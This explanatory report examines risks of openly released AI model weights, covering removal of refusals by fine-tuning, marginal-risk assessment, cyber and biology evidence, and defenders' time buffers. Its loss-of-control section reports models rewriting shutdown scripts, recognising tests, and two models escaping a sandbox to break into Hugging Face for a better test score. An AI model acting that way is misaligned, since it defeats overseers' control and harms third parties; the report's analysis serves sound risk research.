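# Managing the risks of advanced AI when powerful models are openly released

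## What is an open-weight release, and what control does it give up?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer publishes its weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, which together determine what it can do. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through a service the developer controls, such as ChatGPT. Both kinds now include systems that write software, answer expert questions in science and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best closed models are still slightly ahead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind them on 3 December 2026.

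Publishing a model's weights benefits other people. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), researchers can study models they could never have afforded to train, developers can adapt models to minority languages, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the developer gives up most of its means of preventing three kinds of harm. The first is deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into a company's network. The second is accidents, such as a patient following a model's wrong medical advice. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it.

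### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, combines those numbers with its weights, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of those tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

Before training, the weights are random and so is the output. During training, the developer's computers give the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction with the token that actually comes next, and calculate whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error. They then adjust every weight by a small step in the better direction. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts text well, which requires knowledge of grammar and facts and some programming skill. This knowledge and skill are stored across the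 weights.

At this point the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers address this in a second stage called post-training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A chatbot's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes largely from this stage.

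Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes so that the model writes them in the house style. Fine-tuning requires the weights themselves because it works by changing their values. Anyone who has downloaded a model can therefore fine-tune it on anything, including examples in which it complies with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. This can remove the refusals, since the developer also created them by adjusting weights.

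### From closed to open

"Open source" means more than downloadable, though many people use the term for any model they can download. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, reserves it for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that others can replicate the work. Open-source software also usually has a licence that places few conditions on its users. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models fall short on both counts, because Meta attached restrictive conditions and did not release the training code. This is normal for open releases. Analysts for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable ones and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the download page, Moonshot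 AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists that licence under the model's name.

Lambert's examples of fully open models are OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Lambert places Nvidia's Nemotron models between open-weight and fully open, since Nvidia publishes much of their training data but not all of it. The distinction matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does. It matters much less for misuse, because a person who wants to remove a safeguard needs the weights and some examples, but not the original training data.

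Openness is a matter of degree. The table below adapts a scale from Bengio and colleagues and adds a row for models that only people vetted by the developer can download.

| Form of access | What an outsider can do | Who holds the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Developer | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted application | Type requests into the developer's product | Developer | Midjourney v7 |
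| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software | Developer | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Submit examples, then use the adapted model as a service | Developer | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Vetted download | Run and change the model, within agreed terms | Developer and approved recipients | Auditors before a release |
| Public weights | Run, change and pass on the model | Anyone | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
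| Public weights, data and code | All of that, and also repeat or alter the training | Anyone | BLOOM (BigScience), OLMo (Ai2) |

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers modify a model while the developer keeps the file and can inspect both the examples and the result. Researchers have still used such services to break models' safeguards in several experiments, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A vetted download offers even weaker control, which lasts only as long as every recipient keeps the file private. Theft would have the same effect as a leak, even for a model the developer never meant to publish, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

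Some arrangements fit no row neatly. A developer can publish some of a model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody else can run the whole model without the developer's permission. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the same research, Casper says this split design still needs work on security and efficiency.

A developer can move down the table whenever it likes, but it can't move back up once the weights are public. Moonshot AI moved down within two weeks. It first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own applications and API, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the full weights by 4 November 2026. They were available by 5 November. This was a simple form of staged release, the practice of widening access step by step.

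### The controls that go with the weights

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer runs or supervises, and all of the developer's controls depend on this. The developer can check a customer's identity before opening an account. It can screen requests with an input filter, often a smaller model that looks for signs of danger, and screen answers with an output filter. By monitoring usage over time, it can notice and ban a customer who asks for the steps of an attack one harmless-looking piece at a time. When somebody finds a fault, the developer can patch the model for all users at once, or withdraw it.

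When weights are public, requests no longer have to go through the developer, and Casper and colleagues describe how this removes several controls. The developer can't check users' identities, because copies pass from one person to the next and it has no list of who holds them. It can't monitor use, because a model on a private machine sends it no records. It also has no account to close if it learns of abuse. It can still invoke its licence, but it has to find the user first and then go to court.

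A developer can still publish filters alongside the weights, and a business that wants a well-behaved product will probably use them. But filters are separate programs, so anyone else needs no skill to leave them off.

The developer of an open-weight model can post a corrected version and urge people to install it, but can't require them to. The old files keep working, and a user who profits from the fault has every reason to keep them. The developer also can't fully withdraw the model. Moonshot AI could delete its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the site could remove other people's copies. Bengio and colleagues think such removals are a real obstacle to casual wrongdoers. Someone determined will still find a copy that another user has stored or posted elsewhere.

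The only safeguards that come with released weights are those trained into the model, chiefly its tendency to refuse some requests, and users can tamper with these. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them laborious. Many people have already removed them. Casper told an audience that a search of Hugging Face for "uncensored" and "abliterated", hobbyists' terms for a model without its refusals, found about 7,000 models. That figure doesn't measure how many people use the models or for what purpose, which may be writing fiction as well as committing fraud.

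Developers' control over closed models is also imperfect. Users get round refusals with cleverly worded prompts, called jailbreaks, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed at a high rate, although developers have made progress. The fair comparison is therefore between imperfect control over closed models and very little control over open-weight ones. How much danger this difference adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible is a separate question, known as the marginal risk of a release.

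OpenAI has released both open-weight and closed models. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service places before every conversation, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

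In August of the same year, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two cases. They do not describe a fault like GPT-4o's in gpt-oss-120b, but they argue that OpenAI could not have undone one. It could only have posted a better file and a warning. It could not even have made the quick system prompt change it made to GPT-4o that Sunday night, because whoever runs an open-weight model writes the system prompt.

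The GPT-4o update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. A few expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. Two days of ordinary use then exposed the sycophancy that the tests had missed. A developer of open-weight models also learns from ordinary use, but by then it cannot recall the model, so much more depends on the testing it does before publication. Some users want this permanence. A laboratory that builds an experiment on a downloaded model knows that the model will be the same next year.

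### Who publishes open-weight models, and what running one takes

Lambert lists five main developers of open-weight models: Meta in the United States and, in China, Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon also develop open-weight models. Raschka placed Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier, the highest level of capability reached by any closed model. Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed, and OpenAI does the same with its main GPT line.

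The largest of these models are far too big for a home computer. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them in any one step. It uses only a fraction because of a design called mixture of experts. Engineers divide much of the model into blocks, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. In Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot AI developed K3.1 Pro, it selects 16 out of 896. This reduces the calculation needed but not the memory, because all the blocks have to stay loaded in case the next token needs different ones.

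Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, each, so it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Spheron, a company that sells computing time, puts the published file at 1.56 terabytes. A good gaming card holds a few tens of gigabytes. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for serving models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X, and says the model barely fits in a single B300 machine. Running it on Nvidia's older B200s takes at least sixteen chips. Spheron reports that Moonshot AI itself advises 64 chips or more, which makes sense for a service with many customers. The chips don't have to be American, since Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own systems.

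Smaller models need much less hardware. gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion weights, which take up about 60 gigabytes at four bits each and fit on one data-centre chip. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with an even smaller model, which fits on a phone and works without a signal.

People who lack the hardware can rent it. In *Kimi K3*, the rental company Vast.ai offers machines that can run the model and charges only for the time used. Paying a provider by the token to run the model is simpler still. When K3.1 Pro appeared, Moonshot AI's own service charged 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens. Willison (2026) calculated in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this was half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

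Hosting restores some control. A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can check their identities, filter their requests and close their accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. However, a customer turned away by one host can try another, or rent a machine and load a private copy. Fine-tuning a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro usually takes more memory than running it, because the computer has to store the changes it is computing as well as the weights, so fewer people can alter the model than can use it. But if one of them removes the refusals and posts the altered file, everyone else can download it.

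## Does open release make the world riskier?

The argument that it does rests on five premises:

1. Some models have dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. Publishing the weights puts those capabilities in more hands.
3. A model's safeguards do not hold once people have the weights.
4. Attackers gain more from the release than defenders do.
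5. Nobody can undo the release.

If all five are true of a model, releasing it makes serious harm more likely. But they can be true of one model and false of another, or true for hacking and doubtful for biology, so people who argue about open release in general often have different cases in mind.

### How well the premises hold up

The evidence for dangerous capabilities is strongest for cyberattacks. In October 2026, the security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published results for the open-weight model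 Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated corporate networks. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that it did as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model to which Anthropic restricts access so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests. Each successful attack cost about 42 dollars.

A sceptic can reply that a simulated network is not a real company's network. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that DeepSeek's model could help a user find and exploit weaknesses in software but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. This is somewhat reassuring about DeepSeek V4 Pro but less so about Kimi K3.1 Pro, because DeepSeek's model was weaker than the best open-weight models in all five areas Concordia tested. CAISI, a US government testing centre, had also estimated that an earlier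 version of DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier.

Publishing weights widens access, but unevenly. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state agency or a rich criminal group has other ways to get a comparable capability. It can steal weights, train its own model on a closed model's answers, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign release. On this view, open release mostly gives new access to people with little money or skill.

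When Concordia's testers attacked DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards with jailbreaks that they adapted to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but those filters do not come with the download. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks, so AISI did not need a jailbreak.

The best reply is that closed models are a poor standard of safety. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 the same faulty code and asked what was wrong with it, and both found the flaw. An engineer who wants to fix the code and a criminal who wants to exploit it can ask the same question, so a company can't reliably tell them apart even if it monitors every request. Weak safeguards also stop some people. Bengio and colleagues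 expect many users to lack the skill or motive to remove them.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, though Commey adds that closed access can also cause lasting losses, for instance if an intruder compromises the provider or a government captures it. Irreversibility does no harm if the release was a good idea, but it makes a mistaken release much more serious, and developers have no reliable way to rule out a mistake. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

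### Measuring marginal risk

Most of these replies make the same complaint, that the argument counts harms which would have happened anyway. Kapoor and colleagues built a method around this complaint. They break the question of a release's marginal risk into six steps:

1. Name the threat: who would do what, and with what resources.
2. Describe how large that risk already is without open-weight models.
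3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues' cyber example is the automated search for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker, whether a lone hacker or a state, get into a system. This risk long predates language models. Attackers have for years used fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until it breaks. They can also rent tools they cannot build. According to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), ready-made phishing kits and ransomware platforms had already lowered the barrier to entry. Defenders can run the same search tools first, pay outsiders to report bugs and layer their protections so that one flaw does not give access to everything.

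At the evidence step, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which a malicious user had automated this search with an open-weight model. Defenders also stood to benefit, since researchers had used language models to increase the coverage of a popular fuzzer. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low, explicitly assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved.

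Anyone repeating the exercise at the end of 2026 can complete the first three steps with few changes but then has to stop. Attackers have now used open-weight models in real campaigns. AISI's result also makes it harder to choose a baseline. Kimi K3.1 Pro adds nothing to the capabilities that exist in the world if the comparison is with Claude Mythos 5, but most attackers could not use Mythos, and Kimi may add a great deal to what they could use the day before its release. The 2024 verdict was reasonable at the time but should not be carried forward.

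In biology, one concern is that an open model could help an untrained person make a virus capable of causing a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues found that a 2023 study of this threat did not compare the model's help with what the same person could learn from the internet. They cited two 2024 studies in which access to a language model was not significantly more useful than internet access. Information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. Governments can control the sale of raw materials and of the machines that make DNA.

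The newer evidence concerns the laboratory work. Some of this work requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and rarely write down, such as how to tell why an experiment has failed. Zhang reports that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting before releasing it. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Two already public open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well.

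The answer again depends on the baseline. gpt-oss-120b looks like a small addition to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, but a larger one compared with a world with no such models. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, though Bengio and colleagues report that even the versions OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned for harm stayed below its threshold for high capability. The evidence step therefore gives a modest and uncertain increase in risk. The step on ease of defence gives a much worse answer than in the cyber case, because protecting a population against a new virus takes far longer than patching software. A written test, however well designed, also does not show whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

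The method does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to fake sexual images made of people without their consent. They found a considerable marginal risk, because people had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, causing clear, documented harm. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop, and Kapoor and colleagues thought plausible defences were hard to find. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete. Those six may have been right about the danger, but they had not shown how much of it open release added.

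Two and a half years later, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare a model systematically with such baselines, and a comparison at release cannot establish what people will later do with the model, since they can fine-tune it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged other limits of their method. It gives no way to weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot by itself determine whether a model should be released, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

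### Ten small steps

A deeper problem with judging each release by the risk it adds is that small increases compound. Suppose the risk of a serious AI-assisted attack starts at 100 on some scale, and ten developers each release a model in turn. Each compares its model only with the previous one, finds that it adds 5 per cent to the risk, and decides that this is acceptable. After the tenth release, the risk is 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163. That is about 63 per cent higher than at the start, although nobody approved an increase of more than 5 per cent.

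The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. The obvious remedy is to measure every release against the same starting point. In the invented example, a rule that capped the total rise at 20 per cent above the original 100 would allow three releases and block the fourth, which would take the figure to about 122. But the starting point becomes outdated if defences improve. The example assumes that defences do not change over ten releases, whereas real defenders might patch systems or stock up on vaccines in the meantime, and someone would then have to decide how much those measures reduce the risk. Incentives are also a problem, because the developer of each of the ten models can truthfully say that withholding it would lower the total by very little.

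DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 combines both approaches. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to cyberattack, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model under standard procedures if it is weaker than the strongest downloadable model in that area. A model that equals or beats the strongest one needs further tests, mitigations and the approval of an ethics committee. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek will publish its weights only after showing a safety margin below critical thresholds.

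The bottom tier is based purely on marginal risk, so its limit rises as competitors release stronger models. If Moonshot AI publishes a stronger model next month, a DeepSeek model that needed the committee's approval today may no longer need it, although the model itself has not changed. The critical thresholds do not rise when a competitor releases something, so they can stop the gradual rise in risk, provided that DeepSeek sets them well and keeps to them. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement to do so and has not set fixed numerical limits.

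### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

On 24 July 2026, a group of 25 companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The signatories defended open weights on grounds of both competition and security. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and answer attacks. They said this would also let many teams find and repair weaknesses. They warned that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, and that outsiders might not notice when one failed.

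Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposed banning open weights as a category. But he disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he argued, a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defence would take years even in the best case. He compared this defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up covid-19 vaccines. He wanted tests before release to settle the matter.

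Companies on both sides of the debate over open release have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, Meta publishes such models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to look at the evidence.

Commey offers a precise way to state the disagreement between the two sides. Suppose a developer withholds a model, and skilled attackers and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute. If a group's members find one at a constant rate of λ per year, the probability that a member still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). This is also the share of the model's usefulness that its release would add for the group, because members who have already found a substitute gain nothing new.

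In Commey's baseline, skilled attackers find a substitute for the model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. After one year, 39 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would still be without a substitute, so release would help defenders more, as long as the model is at least 78 per cent as useful to a defender as to an attacker. But opportunists, who have no other way to get the capability, would gain almost the full benefit of release. Whether release raises the overall risk then depends on how many opportunists there are, how much harm each can do and how bad an irreversible mistake would be.

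The rates are assumptions, and each of the four release policies Commey compared came out best under some set of them, so the model can't settle who is right. But it does show why open release might be riskier in biology than in cyber. An opportunist with a hacking tool usually does limited damage, whereas one who managed to start a pandemic would do harm that outweighs the benefit of equipping a very large number of defenders.

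#### The evidence in cyber

The best real example supporting the signatories occurred in the same month as their letter, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its security team first tried to analyse the logs with leading models through commercial services. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. The attacking agent, by contrast, "was bound by no usage policy", as the company put it (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Bianco (2026) makes the same complaint about closed models on behalf of incident responders generally in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's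 security research team.

Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and it signed the letter, so it had a reason to publicise the story. The facts still show that defenders need a capable model that will work on real attack code, but open weights are only one way to provide it. A closed provider could also do so by checking who its customers were and relaxing its filters for responders.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) lists routine tasks among the most credible near-term uses of open-weight models in defence, including sorting bug reports, drafting patches and analysing private code that a company can't send to an outside service. Users pay for hardware, engineering and checking instead of access fees, and a cheap model that produces many false alarms can increase the total cost.

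The documented attacks using open models have so far been unspectacular. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a lone operator in Zhuhai, China, whom Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had tracked. The operator connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model act on a computer, and gave it orders over Telegram. When a first attempt failed, the agent searched by itself for other known flaws and tried to exploit three of them, but all three attempts failed because of how the targets had set up their logins. The operator did better working by hand, stealing data through a flaw in a Citrix product and running commands on another system. Unit 42 found no target that the operator had fully compromised.

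The operator also tried closed tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the DeepSeek model ran on DeepSeek's own service, the published weights made no difference to the attack. Unit 42 still considered the campaign proof that a single person can run an automated attack from beginning to end.

States use openly released models too. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malicious software, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The researchers couldn't always tell which model a group had used, but they said DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in China because they perform well and are easy to customise. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI helped. These groups would also have found a substitute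 if open models had been unavailable.

Zhang gives the usual reason to expect attackers to win, which is that they need only one way in, while defenders have to guard them all. Early polls of experts also lean towards a short-term advantage for attackers. Kapoor and colleagues give the usual counterargument, that defenders have better access to their own systems and can monitor them at machine speed. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports one of the few direct tests, a series of contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computers at the same time. When a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the service running, there was no statistically significant difference in success between defenders and attackers trying to get in. However, each contest lasted 15 minutes, too short for most multi-stage attacks to finish, and a real intruder can take weeks.

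As I read the evidence, open weights have helped both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and no study has yet measured which side they helped more.

#### The evidence in biology

The letter of 24 July does not mention biology, so Amodei was not contradicting anything specific in it. The evidence for his worry comes from tests. Concordia found that DeepSeek V4 Pro beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks and might make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work and interpret DNA and protein sequences. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

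Saying that a risk "could not be ruled out" is a much weaker claim than saying it would happen. The two studies from 2024 found that models gave no significant advantage over the internet, but the models they tested are now very old. Biology differs from cyber because defenders take longer to turn a model's help into protection. A security team with a good model can find and fix a flaw the same day, whereas a vaccine team with the same model may design a candidate faster but still has to run trials, build production lines and get the doses into people. Until those steps become faster, Amodei's asymmetry between attack and defense is plausible even if a model helps an attacker only modestly.

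### Loss of control

The risks discussed so far involve people misusing models, but with loss of control, the danger comes from the AI system itself. Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative, and their method is poorly suited to these scenarios, which don't require a malicious user.

People disagree about whether open release increases the risk from misaligned models. Amodei thinks it may, because models can have serious alignment problems (aims or habits that conflict with what people want from them) and nobody can monitor or recall an openly released model. Bengio and colleagues add that a business that builds on an open-weight model inherits its flaws, including any ability to evade monitoring. But the signatories of the July letter argue that many outside researchers can examine an open-weight model and find its flaws sooner.

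Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 26 November 2026, provides the most direct figures. Its testers put the model in situations where a script was going to shut it down. The model rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40 per cent of relevant cases without external guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but the two companies agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no say in the tests or the findings.

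Someone who downloads the weights and adds no filters gets a model closer to the 40 per cent condition, which supports the worry about open release. But the comparison is between the same model with and without filters, and a careful business can add filters to its own copy. Concordia also warns that the model often recognised that it was being tested on shutdown benchmarks, so it might behave differently in ordinary use, for better or worse. The model also showed little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. Without more of those abilities, a system that edits a script in a test is unlikely to escape anyone's control for long.

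Closed models show this tendency too. *Shutdown Resistance in LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several of them, including the closed models GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. The highest rate was 97 per cent, which isn't comparable with Concordia's figure of 40 because the tests differ.

The Hugging Face break-in also involved closed models. According to ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026), two OpenAI models got out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for information that would help them score better on a cybersecurity test. Fortune (2026) described the break-in as apparently among the first real examples of an autonomous AI attack. Keeping the weights private did not prevent it, but it made the response simpler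 because OpenAI knew where the models were running. The company paused parts of its testing infrastructure and added safeguards. If an openly released model did the same on a machine rented by someone else, its developer would not be able to pause it.

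## How long do defenders have before open models catch up?

A dangerous capability usually appears first in a closed model, and some months later in an open-weight model that anyone can download. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an adaptation buffer. Defenders can use it to prepare because they know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Several groups measured the interval in 2026, and their estimates for cyberattack capabilities were mostly between four and seven months.

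### Toner's argument

Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to stop dangerous AI from spreading, much as governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They proposed tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of models that could help terrorists, and building safeguards into the models. Toner agrees that AI may make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons, that some people would try, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she thinks a permanent attempt to stop the spread would fail.

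Toner's reason is that although training the best model in the world costs more each year, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast once one developer has reached it. Often, what first required a world-class computing cluster can be done on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few enormous data centres, but to deny everyone a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Eventually inspectors would have to worry about anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

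Toner would therefore use the buffer to build defences, from better-protected infrastructure to faster vaccine production. She sees two ways to lengthen it. One is to delay the spread of a capability temporarily, and she values the current practice of keeping frontier models private while open equivalents follow later. The other is to forecast better, because people can start preparing as soon as they clearly see a capability coming. She thought they could already see this for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were on the cusp of doing so.

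Toner acknowledges that this may not work. If AI advances very fast, several new threats may arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Operators of critical infrastructure may find it too hard to change their practices in time. A new technique may also suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer at all. Toner limits her argument to misuse. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would protect against loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

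Toner's disagreement with advocates of non-proliferation may be smaller than it looks. She reports that when she presses them, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

### Is the buffer long enough to use?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. It was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack that AISI uses as a test, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so defenders still had time before an open-weight equivalent appeared, but Anthropic alone could not decide how long their head start would last.

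Defenders also tend to move slowly. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Even after developers have written a security fix, it can reach users too late. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of about 1,000 dollars each. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws, but users were at risk until the fixes reached their computers. A buffer of several months is plenty of time to ship a browser update but very little for a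 hospital that has to replace old equipment.

### What AISI measured in July 2026

The most detailed measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for an earlier closed model that had done about as well on the same tests and counted the months between the two releases.

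The first set of tests had 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and cryptography. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, read the charts more exactly and put GLM-5.2's lag at 4.3 months. He placed DeepSeek V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5, which would make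 its lag a little longer than five months.

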